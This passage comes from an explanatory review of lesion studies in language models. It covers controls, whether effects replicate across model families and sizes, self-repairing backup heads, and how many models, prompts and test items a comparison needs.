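Control contrasts can show what kind of damage a lesion does. One control reverses the right answer, as in "The key to the cabinets is on the table". A model that now prefers "is" everywhere will pass this pair and fail the original, while a model that has lost agreement will do poorly on both. Another control is an easier version of the same contrast. In *The emergence of number and syntax units in LSTM language models* (2019), researchers removed units related to sentence structure from an LSTM, an older kind of network. Agreement got worse in sentences with another noun between the subject and the verb,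 and in most of these tests the loss was significantly larger than in 1,000 random lesions of the same size. Kryvosheieva and colleagues drew only four random sets, which is enough to estimate an average but not to show how often a random lesion would match a particular one.

Strengthening a component is another control, since general damage would rarely improve a model's grammar. *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models* amplified three attention heads in Pythia 1B that it had linked to sentences with a displaced phrase, such as "Brett knew what many waiters find". Accuracy on these sentences rose, or stayed the same where it was already near its maximum. Subject-verb agreement also improved, but only in sentences where a phrase or clause separated the verb from its subject. This suggests that the heads help connect distant words in more than one construction.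 The comparison was possible only because BLiMP covers both kinds of sentence.

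## Do lesion effects recur in other model families and in larger models?

Some broad lesion effects recur across models. Feed-forward damage shifts symptoms in a similar direction in three model families, and removing the units that respond most to sentences disrupted language in all ten models tested. But to repeat a lesion in a second model, a researcher has to decide which part to damage, and the heads that carry out a task can differ even between two training runs of the same design. A lesion that breaks a small model may also have no visible effect on a larger one.

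### Finding the counterpart

Layer 12 is three quarters of the way through Llama 3.2-1B but less than halfway through Gemma 3-1B, and the two models' head numbers don't correspond at all. Researchers therefore match components in other ways, which support different conclusions.

| Matched by | Example | What agreement between models would show |
|---|---|---|
| Type of matrix | All gate matrices in Llama and in Gemma | A matrix's place in the formula affects how a model breaks down |
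| Relative depth | Layer 8 of 16 and layer 13 of 26 | Models are vulnerable at similar stages of processing |
| Response to a localiser | The 1% of units that respond most to sentences | Each model has units that respond to sentences and matter for language |
| Pattern of harm | Which lesions harm which tasks | Models divide tasks among their parts in similar ways |

None of these methods shows that two components compute the same thing. Matching by type averages over many layers, so it provides no evidence about any one gate matrix. A localiser always returns a top 1% of units, even in a model without specialised units, so the researcher still has to lesion those units and compare the result with random damage. The search for aphasia-like lesions covered 11 models, but it picked a new set of heads in each, so it didn't match components across models.

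### Why raw profiles look alike

Roll and colleagues matched components by type and compared symptom profiles between the Llama, Gemma and OLMo families. The average cosine similarity was 0.936 for attention damage and 0.944 for feed-forward damage. These values are near ceiling, as Roll and colleagues note, but we can learn little about lesions from them.

Suppose that feed-forward damage in one family causes four symptoms in 40, 39, 3 and 1% of responses, and in another family in 40, 39, 1 and 3%. The cosine between these profiles is

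(40×40 + 39×39 + 3×1 + 1×3) / (40² + 39² + 3² + 1²) = 3127 / 3131 = 0.999

The two rarer symptoms are reversed, but this barely lowers the cosine because the first two symptoms contribute almost everything to both sums. In the real data, repetition loops and drift off topic dominate the cosine in the same way. Undamaged models also loop and drift, so two of them from different families might have a cosine nearly as high.

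An ordinary correlation subtracts each profile's own mean, but this barely helps, and the correlation in this example is still 0.997. The common symptoms have to be removed one by one, and there are two simple ways to do this. The first is to subtract each symptom's average rate over all lesions in the same model, which gives a centred profile. The second is to subtract the attention profile from the feed-forward profile, which gives a difference vector.

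Suppose attention damage has the opposite profile to feed-forward damage in each family, causing the symptoms in 40, 39, 1 and 3% of responses in the first family and 40, 39, 3 and 1% in the second. The average in both families is (40, 39, 2, 2). The centred feed-forward profiles are (0, 0, 1, −1) and (0, 0, −1, 1), and the difference vectors point the same way but are twice as long. Either method gives a cosine of −1, which is correct because the two families respond to the same lesion in opposite ways.

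### Three families, one rough direction

The difference vectors from the three families point in a similar direction. Their cosines with the pooled difference ranged from 0.69 to 0.95. Each family is part of the pool, which raises these values but can't explain all of the agreement. If the three vectors were at right angles to one another, their squared cosines with any weighted average of the three would add up to exactly 1, but here they add up to at least 1.85.

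The result does not depend on any single model family. For the six symptoms that Roll and colleagues highlight, the average difference stayed between 1.16 and 1.37 points when they left out one family at a time. The difference was positive in ten of the 12 combinations of family and severity. The exceptions were Gemma and Llama at 25% severity, where lesions have the smallest effect.

The similarity across families may still come mostly from a difference in the amount of damage, since the vectors would also be similar if feed-forward damage were slightly more harmful in all three families. Three families are also too few for a test at that level to reach significance (p = .333).

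Roll and colleagues also tested their classifier for feed-forward and attention lesions on a family left out of its training. Its balanced accuracy was 55%, barely above chance. Accuracy was only 57% on an unseen severity within the families used in training, so the change of family explains little of the poor performance. Even in those families, the profile of a single lesion is weak evidence of which kind of matrix was damaged. The family result therefore supports a claim about averages over hundreds of lesions, and would hardly help anyone predict what one lesion will do to a new model.

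### Units that respond to sentences

Lesions have much larger effects when a localiser selects the units. AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2025), in *The LLM Language Network*, looked for language-selective units in 18 models with materials that neuroscientists use to find the language areas of the brain. They ran each model on 240 sentences of 12 words and 240 strings of 12 made-up words, and recorded every entry of the residual stream after each layer. They selected as language units the 1% of entries that were most reliably more active for the sentences than for the made-up words. Llama 3.1-8B has 32 layers with 4,096 entries each, so they selected 1,310 of its 131,072 entries.

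They lesioned these units in ten of the 18 models, from the GPT-2, Gemma, Llama, Mistral, Falcon and Phi families. Accuracy on BLiMP's minimal pairs fell by 23.9 points on average, compared with 1.9 points after random lesions of the same size. The loss ranged from 8.5 points in GPT2-XL to 33.4 in Llama-2-13B. Several models ended near chance, so the upper end of this range mostly reflects how far accuracy could fall before reaching chance.

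The losses are larger than those Kryvosheieva and colleagues found when they used a separate localiser for each BLiMP phenomenon. In their study, removing 1% of units lowered the scores of seven models by between 0.8 and 20.9 points. The contrast between sentences and made-up words is much broader, so it can pick out units that are necessary for processing or producing nearly any text.

AlKhamissi and colleagues gave five of the models the opening "The quick brown fox", which every intact model completed with "jumps over the lazy dog". After the lesion, Mistral repeated "fool", Falcon produced run-together words such as "SomeSReadWhenISearchSome", and Llama 3.1 looped through fragments such as "_of_An_O". The output of all five models broke down, but differently in each. These are single examples, but they show why a similar loss of accuracy isn't enough to establish that two models have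 similar symptoms.

AlKhamissi and colleagues also note a limit of their comparison with the brain. People with damaged language areas can often still do arithmetic or reason about other people, whereas a model without its language units can't understand a written question on any subject. The lesions therefore show that all ten models need these units for language, but not that they need them only for language.

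### Reasoning and social inference

The same method worked much less consistently for other abilities. AlKhamissi and colleagues looked for reasoning units by comparing activity on 100 hard and 100 easy arithmetic problems, and for social units by comparing activity on ten stories about a person with a false belief and ten about an outdated photograph or map. They lesioned the top 1% of each in ten instruction-tuned models.

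On multiple-choice mathematics problems, lesioning the reasoning units reduced accuracy clearly more than lesioning random units in only Phi-3.5-Mini, Llama-2-13B and an instruction-tuned Gemma 7B. In Phi, accuracy fell from 40.3% to 32.1% when the reasoning units were lesioned, but was 41.6% after random lesions. In Qwen2.5-3B, it fell by about nine points after either kind of lesion. Llama-2-7B and Falcon scored 28.0% and 24.8% before any lesion, close to the 25% expected from guessing among four options. Their results are not evidence against reasoning units, because the test couldn't have detected them in these models.

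Removing the social units had a fairly specific effect in four models from the Llama, Mistral and Gemma families. It lowered accuracy on questions about false beliefs by 5 to 12 points more than random lesions did, and hardly lowered accuracy on questions about true beliefs. But in Phi, removing the selected units and removing random ones both reduced accuracy on false beliefs from 50.6% to 17.7% and raised accuracy on true beliefs to about 97% or more. The damaged model had probably started to name the object's real location whatever the person in the story believed. In Qwen2.5-3B, random lesions did far more harm than selected ones, leaving accuracy on false beliefs at 46.9% compared with 77.1%.

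The method also failed in tests with larger models and more benchmarks. *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks* (Jamaa, AlKhamissi and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up by some of the same researchers, tested 11 language models and five models that also accept images, with 3 to 90 billion weights. It compared the effects of removing the most responsive 1% of units, the least responsive 1%, and 15 random sets. Removing the most responsive units did not do significantly more harm than removing the controls on any of six benchmarks. On the mathematics problems, removing the least responsive units did the most harm. Removing the arithmetic units hurt social reasoning more than removing the social units did.

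*Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (August 2026) suggests that language models, at least large ones, have specialised parts for reasoning. Han, Andreas and colleagues tested six models with 24 to 123 billion weights, from the Mistral, Qwen, OLMo and Llama families, on 46 tasks in four domains: language, formal reasoning (arithmetic, logic and code), physical reasoning and social reasoning.

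They used attribution patching to estimate how much each feed-forward neuron affects the answer, instead of comparing activity on two kinds of story. Each problem had an alternative version with a different answer, such as 86 + 16 for 86 + 15. For each task, they took the 0.1% of neurons with the largest estimated effects, replaced their activity with that from the alternative version, and measured the loss of accuracy on all the other tasks.

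| Domain the neurons came from | Loss on other tasks in the domain | Loss on tasks in other domains |
|---|---|---|
| Language | 20.4 points | under 0.5 points |
| Formal reasoning | 32.0 points | 3.0 points |
| Physical reasoning | 16.0 points | 4.1 points |
| Social reasoning | 7.9 points | 2.0 points |

After a language lesion, the models made grammatical errors but largely kept their ability to reason. After a physical-reasoning lesion, they wrote grammatical sentences but drew wrong conclusions. This pattern appears in four model families and is close to the double dissociation that Teuber wanted.

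Han and colleagues also compared models without matching neurons. Each model had 2,070 results, one for each pairing of a lesion with a different task. They used Kendall's tau to measure how similarly two models ranked these results. Tau is the share of pairs of results ranked in the same order minus the share ranked in opposite orders. Tau averaged 0.59 over the 15 pairs of models.

Part of this agreement comes from the division into domains. Tau would be about 0.40 if two models agreed only that every lesion from a task's own domain hurts that task more than any lesion from another domain. The remaining agreement shows that the models also share finer patterns, though some of these may reflect near-duplicate tasks, such as the same sums written in digits and in words.

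One possible reason the localisers missed what Han and colleagues found is that stories about false beliefs and false photographs differ in many ways, so a unit can respond to the difference without affecting the answer. Attribution patching selects units by their estimated effect on the answer, using prompts that differ in one relevant detail. This difference in method would also explain why the language lesions in the two studies had such different consequences. A comparison between sentences and made-up words finds units that any written task needs, while a comparison between "the key" and "the keys" finds neurons that handle grammatical number.

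The studies also differ in the kind of lesion they use. Swapping in activity from a nearly identical prompt is milder than setting it to zero, but Han and colleagues report similar results whether they replace activity with zeros or with averages. Model size may matter too. When Han and colleagues repeated the analysis on GPT-2, which can't do the reasoning tasks, they found a division between language and everything else but not between the three kinds of reasoning. A specialised part for a task may exist only in models that can do the task, in which case a lesion study of a small model that can't do it wouldn't find that part.

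### Different heads from the same design

Model families differ in design, training data and random starting weights. Changing only the starting weights can move a task to different heads. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (Xu, 2026) trained a small model with 51 million weights and 128 attention heads six times, using a different random seed each time. The model had to recall a code word from earlier in the text. All six versions learned the task, but each used different heads.

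In one version, four heads in the first layer attended back to the code word. Removing them cut accuracy from about 96% to 20%, while removing four other heads from that layer had no effect. A general claim about what those heads do, based on this result, would have been wrong for the other five versions. Similarly, the food-word effect that Hinton and Shallice found in one network did not appear in their second.

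The type of head does recur. Xu looked for induction heads, which help a model continue a repeated sequence. After "A B … A", they attend to "B", so the model can predict it again. A head counted as part of the circuit if it gave "B" at least 50 times as much attention as it gave the average token. Xu found a circuit of three to six such heads in every model tested, including Pythia, OLMo and a mixture-of-experts model. Removing the circuit did more harm than removing the same number of random heads from the same layers.

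This form of generalisation is useful because it helps a researcher find the heads in a new model even though their numbers differ. But the evidence from the larger models is weaker than it seems. Before any lesion, the three models with about 1 billion active weights scored only 1.0 to 4.8% on the test of random repeated words. Those scores are well above chance, since there are thousands of possible words, but a fall from 1% to zero is little evidence of how the models ordinarily use repetition.

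The choice of lesion can also create or hide differences between families. Seth, Gosalia and colleagues (2026) present CircuitKIT, a software library for finding and testing circuits, in *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability*. They warn that a circuit's faithfulness score depends on what replaces the activity outside the circuit, such as zeros, averages or activity from another input, and that changing the replacement can reverse the ranking of two search methods.

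The same replacement can be a mild change in one model and an extreme one in another, which complicates comparisons between families. Zero is near the usual activity of many units in some models but far from it in others, as the agreement lesions in GPT-2 showed. Patching in activity from a second prompt keeps each model closer to its normal range. Two families can therefore show similar lesion effects under patching and different ones under zeroing, even though they carry out the task in the same way. Researchers who use only one replacement can't tell whether a difference in effects comes from the replacement or from a real difference between the families.

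### Base and instruction-tuned variants

Developers usually train a base model to continue text and then tune a copy to follow instructions. The copy has the same layers and starts from the base model's weights, so each matrix in one variant has an exact counterpart in the other. Roll and colleagues studied two such pairs, one from Llama and one from OLMo. Symptom burden was 81% lower in the tuned variants than in the base variants, but the symptom profiles of base and tuned variants correlated at 0.857.

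Testing whether tuning makes a model more resistant to damage requires comparing how much each variant's symptom rate rises above its own undamaged rate. Even without a lesion, a base model often answers a question by continuing with more questions, or falls into a loop, and the scorer counts these as symptoms. Suppose a base model averages 2.0 symptoms per response before a lesion and 2.1 after it, while its tuned variant averages 0.2 before and 0.4 after. After the lesion, the tuned model has 81% fewer symptoms than the base model, but the lesion added twice as many symptoms to the tuned model as to the base model.

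Like the raw cosines, the correlation could be high simply because looping and drifting are the most common symptoms in both variants. A correlation between difference vectors would be more informative, particularly for these two pairs, because the variants in each differ only in tuning.

A difference in tuning can also look like a difference between families. When Roll and colleagues paired feed-forward and attention lesions that disturbed the next-token probabilities equally, the median distance between their profiles was 15.9 points in Gemma and 41.1 in Llama. But the Gemma model was tuned, while the Llama model was a base model. Symptoms that occur in nearly half of responses also vary more by chance than rare ones, so the base model's distances would probably have been larger whatever its family.

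As far as researchers have checked, tuning seems to have little effect on where language-selective units are located. AlKhamissi and colleagues found that these units had a similar distribution over the layers before and after tuning. We would expect this if tuning mostly changes how a model uses abilities it already has, although a similar distribution doesn't prove that the individual units are the same.

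### Larger models

Roll and colleagues' evidence on size comes mainly from Qwen2.5-7B. Lesions in a single layer caused no symptoms the scorer could detect, and damaging pairs of components had minimal effects. But when they damaged the gate matrices in several layers at once, at a severity of only 25%, 41% of responses contained repetition loops. The same damage to the key matrices produced loops in 2% of responses.

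This shows that gate damage can break a larger model. It is weaker evidence that the contrast between feed-forward and attention damage holds at this size, because looping is a single symptom that greedy decoding encourages, and a gate lesion erases far more weights than a key lesion of equal severity. Key damage began to have an effect at 75% severity, as we would expect if the two lesions differed mainly in strength.

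This test also can't isolate the effect of size, because the main study of small models included no Qwen model. But a Qwen model with 3 billion weights failed badly on minimal pairs after a single gate lesion in an early layer, so having a few billion weights doesn't by itself protect a model from damage to one layer.

AlKhamissi and colleagues' results allow a cleaner comparison because they include three pairs of models, each pair from the same family but different in size. The table shows how many points of BLiMP accuracy each model lost as the researchers removed more of its language-selective units.

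| Model | 0.125% of units | 0.25% | 0.5% | 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-Large | 6.8 | 10.9 | 14.2 | 17.5 |
| GPT2-XL | 1.7 | 5.3 | 6.2 | 8.5 |
| Gemma-2B | 24.8 | 26.6 | 28.6 | 29.5 |
| Gemma-7B | 17.5 | 20.6 | 18.0 | 32.8 |
| Llama-2-7B | 18.8 | 21.4 | 28.6 | 29.6 |
| Llama-2-13B | 3.4 | 10.0 | 33.6 | 33.4 |

At the two smallest doses, the larger model in each pair lost less performance, even though the researchers removed more units from it. In Gemma and Llama, this advantage disappeared at 1%, where both sizes were close to chance. The pattern fits Roll and colleagues' suggestion that larger models need a stronger lesion before they break down. However, the comparison covers just three pairs, and GPT2-XL is the only larger model that still clearly lost less than its smaller counterpart at the highest dose.

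Testing only one dose would have been misleading here. Removing 0.125% of units severely impairs the 7B model but appears to have almost no effect on Llama-2-13B, while at 0.5% the 13B model appears more fragile. Studies testing whether a finding holds in a larger model should therefore compare harm across a range of doses.

### Components that step in for lost ones

Lesioning one layer may harm a larger model less because that layer is a smaller share of the whole. The larger model may also have components that do the same work at the same time (redundancy), or components that take over only when others fail (self-repair).

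The best-studied case is indirect object identification, the name-completion task, in GPT-2 small. Three attention heads, called name movers, normally copy the right name to the output. The model's preference for the right name over the other one is 2.57 on a logarithmic scale, and removing all three heads changes it by only 0.28. Eight backup heads, which do little in the intact model, compensate for the loss. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) removed the name movers and the backups together, and the damage was 1.9 times the sum of their separate effects.

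An ordinary lesion study would miss both groups. The name movers look unimportant because the backups replace them, and the backups look unimportant because the name movers are still working. Gong and colleagues therefore measure each candidate head u twice:

growth(u) = effect of removing u after the main heads are gone − effect of removing u while they are present

Suppose that removing a backup head changes the output by 0.01 in the intact model and by 0.31 after the main heads are removed. The growth in its effect is 0.30. Removing a head with an unrelated job might change the output by 0.25 both times, so the growth is zero, although the effect in the intact model is larger than the backup's.

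Gong and colleagues removed three of GPT-2's heads and ranked the other 141 by growth. One of the eight known backups ranked above a randomly chosen other head 94.1% of the time, compared with 66.5% for the best method that used only the intact model. When they removed other sets of three heads that did similar damage at similar depths, the figure fell to about 40%, slightly worse than chance. So the backups respond to the loss of the original three heads, not to damage in general.

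Researchers tested whether the heads with the highest growth did the repair by removing the name movers while holding these heads at their normal output, so that they couldn't compensate. The preference for the right name then fell sharply. In eight other models from six architecture families, adding the heads that the method found made circuits more complete than adding the same number of random heads. Self-repair is therefore probably common, although researchers have documented the backups in detail only for GPT-2.

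Backup components complicate comparisons between model families. The same type of head might do the same job in Llama and Gemma, but if only Llama has a backup for it, removing it will harm Gemma and leave Llama almost unchanged. When removing a single component has no effect, the component may do nothing or it may have a backup. To find out which, a researcher has to remove components together as well as separately.

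Damage to several layers broke the 7-billion-weight Qwen model, while damage to one did not. Backups could explain this, but the model might also just tolerate a certain total amount of damage before it starts to loop. If it had backups, we would expect damage to some combinations of layers to be far more harmful than damage to others of the same size. Gong and colleagues' comparison of matched sets would be a good way to test this. Their results don't show whether larger models have more backups than small ones.

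### A few critical units

Some units in a model have no substitute. The smallest lesion in Gemma-2B removed 46 of its 36,864 units and lowered BLiMP accuracy from 81.1% to 56.3%, most of the way to chance. Removing 46 random units had no effect. The size of the drop varied widely across models. A lesion of the same relative size lowered accuracy by 22.0 points in Phi-3.5-Mini but by only 2.3 points in Llama 3.1-8B.

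These results don't contradict self-repair. GPT-2's backups take over for heads that add one specific piece of information near the end of the model. In contrast, every later layer reads from a unit of the residual stream. If many later components depend on that unit's usual value, none of them can restore it for all the others.

A few critical units can also distort the random controls. Random lesions of up to 0.5% of Gemma-2B's units barely lower its BLiMP score, but random lesions of 1% lower it by 8.9 points on average over three draws. One draw that included a critical unit could account for nearly all of that drop. With only three draws, the average is a poor guide to the effect of a typical random lesion, and with three different draws the selected units might have stood out more in Gemma than in any other family.

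## How many models, prompts and test items does a comparison need?

Three random draws were too few to show how a typical random lesion affects Gemma-2B. Researchers also often test too few models, damaging a handful of them thousands of times and then drawing conclusions about language models in general. A test of whether a finding holds across model families needs at least six families to reach significance, and about twelve to be reasonably reliable. Within one model, detecting a moderate loss of accuracy takes a few hundred test items, or more if the items resemble one another.

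### How 112,426 responses become three observations

Roll and colleagues scored 112,426 responses from damaged models, but the number of independent observations depends on the claim being tested. To compare feed-forward with attention damage, they averaged the responses within several kinds of unit and calculated the profile distance for each.

| Unit of analysis | Number of units | Profile distance (points) | p |
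|---|---|---|---|
| Stratum (one layer of one model at one severity) | 360 | 3.73 | .0004 |
| Prompt | 20 | 3.20 | < .0001 |
| Model variant | 5 | 3.93 | .091 |
| Model family | 3 | 3.64 | .333 |

The distance hardly changes from row to row, so the effect is about the same size whichever unit the analysis uses. But the evidence for a claim about all model families comes from three cases, not 360.

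Even the 360 strata are not fully independent, because they come from only 90 layers, each lesioned at four severities. A layer that is unusually sensitive at 75% severity will probably be sensitive at 100% too. When the comparison used only full erasure, with one stratum per layer, the distance was larger (8.05 points) but the evidence was weaker (p = .018).

Biologists use the word pseudoreplication for counting repeated measurements as independent cases. *What exactly is ‘N’ in cell culture and animal experiments?* (Lazic, Clarke-Williams and Munafò, 2018) gives the example of a hypothetical researcher who tests whether male mice have heavier brains than female mice by weighing the brain of one male and one female five times each. This gives ten numbers but no information about how much mice of the same sex differ. Of the 200 animal studies surveyed in the paper, 46% made this kind of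 mistake and only 22% clearly avoided it.

Another of their examples is closer to the problem with model families. To test whether outbred mice are smarter than inbred ones, a researcher needs several strains of each, because any two strains may differ in intelligence for unrelated reasons. Testing more mice from the same two strains doesn't solve this problem. Similarly, more responses from Llama, Gemma and OLMo would describe those three families more precisely, but would reveal little about a fourth. Lazic and colleagues add that no statistical method can correct this after the experiment.

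### Prompts are a sample too

In 1973 the psychologist Herbert Clark described a related mistake, the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy, in which researchers test a sample of words and treat the result as true of all words.

Ball, Chen and Herley (2024), in *Can We Count on LLMs?*, explain the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy with a thought experiment. Suppose people spell nouns and verbs equally well, but the nouns in one researcher's random sample happen to be easier than the verbs. With enough participants, the experiment will show a highly significant advantage for nouns. A second researcher, who happens to pick easier verbs, will find the opposite. Each result holds only for the words tested, and adding participants just makes both researchers more confident, because everyone spells the same words. Forster and Dickinson, in *More on the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy*, found that false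 positives can be at least ten times as common as intended in extreme cases, so a test with an intended false positive rate of 5% could have an actual rate of 50%.

Prompts can cause the same problem. Ball and colleagues asked GPT-4 to count how often "mango" appeared in a list of 15 words. With one wording it was right in 61.2% of 500 trials, which by the usual formula has a margin of error of about 4 points. That margin reflects only the choice of lists, and an equivalent wording raised accuracy by 27 points, to 88.6%.

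In Roll and colleagues' table, the prompt-level test treats the 20 prompts as a sample but takes the five models as given, while the family-level test does the reverse. A researcher who wants to generalise to new models and new prompts has to treat both as samples. Statisticians call these crossed random effects, because every model answers every prompt. If m models each answer p prompts, the variance of the average difference between two lesions is roughly

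variance = V₁/m + V₂/p + V₃/(m × p)

V₁ is how much the true difference varies between models, V₂ is how much it varies between prompts, and V₃ is the variation specific to one model's response to one prompt, including chance. The standard error is the square root of this variance. The table below uses invented standard deviations of 5, 5 and 50 points, whose squares are V₁, V₂ and V₃. A large V₃ is realistic because a single response either has a symptom or doesn't.

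| Models | Prompts | Responses per lesion | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 20 | 60 | 7.2 |
| 3 | 2,000 | 6,000 | 3.0 |
| 12 | 20 | 240 | 3.7 |
| 12 | 200 | 2,400 | 1.8 |

Adding prompts can't make up for having too few models, because it doesn't reduce V₁/m. With three models, the standard error is about 2.9 points even with a million prompts. Twelve models with 200 prompts each give a more precise estimate than three models with 2,000 each, and require fewer than half as many responses.

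Researchers can estimate these variances from their data, within limits. *DEPART* (2026), which compares seven models across about 18 benchmarks and 54 languages, leaves out the variation specific to each combination of model, benchmark and language, because with one observation per combination it cannot be separated from noise. A lesion study with one response per combination of model, lesion and prompt has the same limitation. Three families also give almost no information about how much families vary. If the estimated standard deviation between families is 5 points, its 95% interval runs from about 2.6 to 31 points.

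### The smallest p-value that three families can give

Roll and colleagues used a sign-flip test to get the p-values for families and variants, as they did for prompts. If the type of damage made no difference, each family's list of differences would be just as likely to come out with all its signs reversed. The test therefore computes the distance for every combination of reversed and unreversed lists, and the p-value is the share of combinations that give a distance at least as large as the observed one.

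With n families there are 2ⁿ combinations. One is the real data, in which no family's signs change. Another reverses every family's signs, which flips every sign in the average list but leaves its length, and so the distance, unchanged. At least two combinations therefore match the real distance, so the p-value can't be smaller than 2/2ⁿ.

Many programs try only a random selection of combinations, which may leave out the real data, so they add one to both the number of matches and the number of combinations. *Permutation p-values should never be zero* (2016) points out that without this correction, a program can report a p-value of exactly zero, which is impossible when every combination is tried. With the correction, the smallest possible value is 3/(2ⁿ + 1).

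| Units | Smallest p, full list | Smallest p, with one added |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | .250 | .333 |
| 5 | .063 | .091 |
| 6 | .031 | .046 |
| 10 | .0020 | .0029 |

Roll and colleagues report p-values of .333 for three families and .091 for five variants, which are the minimum values in the last column. No effect, however large, could have reached .05, so these tests, which they describe as underpowered, had zero power at the 5% level. *Inference with few treated units* (2025) warns of this problem with sign-change tests in general. A test needs at least six units to reach .05, with or without the correction.

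These p-values aren't evidence against the finding either. A p-value reaches its minimum only if the real data give a longer distance than every other combination, which requires each family's differences to point in broadly the same direction as the combined differences of the other two. The families therefore do agree, but there are too few of them for this to be surprising. Such agreement would occur by chance one time in four among three families, and one time in 16 among five independent variants.

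When there are many units, the number of combinations tried also limits how small the p-value can be. With 5,000 random combinations and the correction, the p-value for the 360 strata could not have fallen below .0002. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) states the smallest p-value its sign-flip test can give. If more papers did this, readers could tell a weak effect from a test that could not have detected a strong one.

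### How many families are enough?

With six families, a significant result is possible but not likely. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (Card et al., 2020) defines statistical power as the probability that a test detects an effect that really exists, and treats 80% as the conventional minimum. A significant result from a small, low-powered study also usually overestimates the effect, because only a sample that happened to show an unusually large effect could have passed the threshold.

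Researchers can easily calculate power at family level with a two-sided sign test. They predict a direction in advance, such as "unclear meaning is more common after feed-forward damage", and count the families that agree. If the type of damage made no difference, each family would agree with probability 0.5. The last two columns give the power if that probability is actually 0.9 or 0.8.

| Families | Agreements needed for p < .05 | Power at 0.9 | Power at 0.8 |
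|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 6 | 0.53 | 0.26 |
| 8 | 8 | 0.43 | 0.17 |
| 9 | 8 | 0.77 | 0.44 |
| 12 | 10 | 0.89 | 0.56 |

With six families, all six have to agree, so the power is 0.9⁶ = 0.53. Eight families give less power because all eight have to agree, but with nine the test allows one exception. A researcher who can get eight families should therefore try hard to find a ninth.

When all three tested model families agree on the direction of an effect, the 95% interval for the share of all families that would agree runs from 29 to 100%, so the effect might still go in the opposite direction in most families.

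Estimating the size of an effect takes even more models. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units*, the lesion study that used the BLiMP minimal pairs, reports the drop in accuracy for each of seven models: 0.76, 3.92, 4.13, 5.28, 5.54, 12.72 and 20.91 points. The mean is 7.61 and the standard deviation is 6.9, so the standard error is 6.9/√7, or 2.6 points. With so few models, the 95% interval extends 2.45 standard errors either side of the mean, from about 1.2 to 14.0 points.

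The lesions probably lower accuracy in most models of this kind, since all seven models lost some. But the typical loss could be trivial or severe, and without Gemma the mean loss would fall to 5.4 points. With this much variation, a researcher would need about 17 models to detect a mean drop of 5 points with 80% power.

Kryvosheieva and colleagues tested each model on 33,500 held-out sentence pairs, enough to estimate its accuracy quite precisely. Nearly all of the uncertainty comes from real differences between the models, so testing ten times as many pairs would leave the interval almost exactly as wide.

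### How many test items are enough?

For a claim about one model, the number of test items matters most. In Roll and colleagues' 20-item check on Qwen2.5-7B, lesions caused no drop in accuracy. Suppose that none of the 20 pairs went from right to wrong. If the lesion makes a fraction f of all such pairs go wrong, the chance of seeing no failures in 20 pairs is (1 − f)²⁰. This chance is 5% when f is 0.139, so the check is compatible with a failure rate of up to about 14%.

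McNemar's test, which Card and colleagues describe as the standard one for comparing two models on the same items, uses only the items whose outcome changed. If a lesion has no overall effect, each change is equally likely to be a loss or a gain. The exact form of the test is therefore another sign test, and the smallest drop that reaches .05 is six losses with no gains. In a set of 20 pairs, that is a drop of 30 percentage points, so no smaller drop in the check could have been significant.

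Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives a formula for the number of items. Simplified for minimal pairs, whose scores involve no random sampling, it is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × V / δ²

Here δ is the smallest drop worth detecting, and V is the variance of the change from item to item. The two constants correspond to a 5% significance threshold and 80% power. Suppose 10% of pairs change outcome, 7.5% from right to wrong and 2.5% from wrong to right. The drop is then 5 points, and V is 0.10 − 0.05² = 0.0975. The formula gives 306 pairs, and a slightly more exact one gives about 310. Detecting a drop of 2 points, with the same 10% changing, would take nearly 2,000 pairs.

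Testing the intact and damaged models on the same pairs requires far fewer pairs than testing them on separate sets. With separate sets, detecting a fall from 80% to 75% would take about 1,090 pairs for each model.

These numbers assume that the items are independent. Miller shows how misleading this can be with DROP, a reading test that has 9,622 questions about only 588 passages. The standard error was 0.44 points when Miller treated the questions as independent, but 1.34 after allowing for the shared passages. The 9,622 questions were therefore worth only about 1,000 independent ones. A common approximation for items in groups of k is

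effective number = n / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

where r is the correlation between items in the same group. For a thousand minimal pairs from one template with a correlation of only 0.01, the effective number is 91. Adding more pairs from that template can never raise it above 100. It is usually much better to add templates.

Researchers often ignore such groupings. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a 2026 finding by Messing that the standard errors reported in typical language model evaluations are 40 to 60% too small. A 95% confidence interval would then include the true value only 57 to 76% of the time.

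When models answer in free text, greedy decoding removes the variation between repeated answers to one prompt, but it can increase the variation between prompts. In Miller's example of true-or-false questions, always taking the likelier answer triples the variance between questions, which makes the total variance the same as with one randomly sampled answer per question. Averaging four sampled answers per question halves that total. Roll and colleagues' greedy responses are therefore reproducible but not necessarily more precise than sampled ones.

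### Models that are not independent

Models, like test items, are often not independent of each other. A tuned model starts from its base model's weights, so Roll and colleagues' two pairs of base and tuned variants don't count as four independent models. Models from different families may have learned from much of the same web text. Some small models are trained by distillation, which means they learn to imitate the outputs of another, usually larger, model. Models with different names can also have a common ancestor, as VisualCLA and LLaVA do.

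The approximation for grouped items applies here too. If lesion effects correlate at 0.1 between any two of twelve models, the twelve provide about as much information as six independent models. Researchers have not measured this correlation for lesion effects, so it is best to treat the power figures for families as upper limits.

A statistical analysis can separate differences between model families, models and variants. *Multilingual GSM-Symbolic* (2026), a study of how problem-solving ability carries over between languages, does this with a random effect for each level. This keeps two variants of one model from counting as two families. It can't correct for training data shared by all the families, because the sample includes no models trained without that data.

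Researchers can get more independent units with little compute by training one small model design several times from different random seeds, as Xu did with six versions of a 51-million-weight model. A comparison across six such versions can reach a p-value of .03, but it tests whether a finding survives retraining on the same data, not whether it holds in another model family.

Seeds are still useful as a baseline for comparing families. If a lesion's effect varies as much between seeds as between families, the differences between Llama and Gemma may come from chance in training rather than from their designs or data. A researcher needs several seeds of at least one design to tell these explanations apart.

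### Many symptoms, many chances

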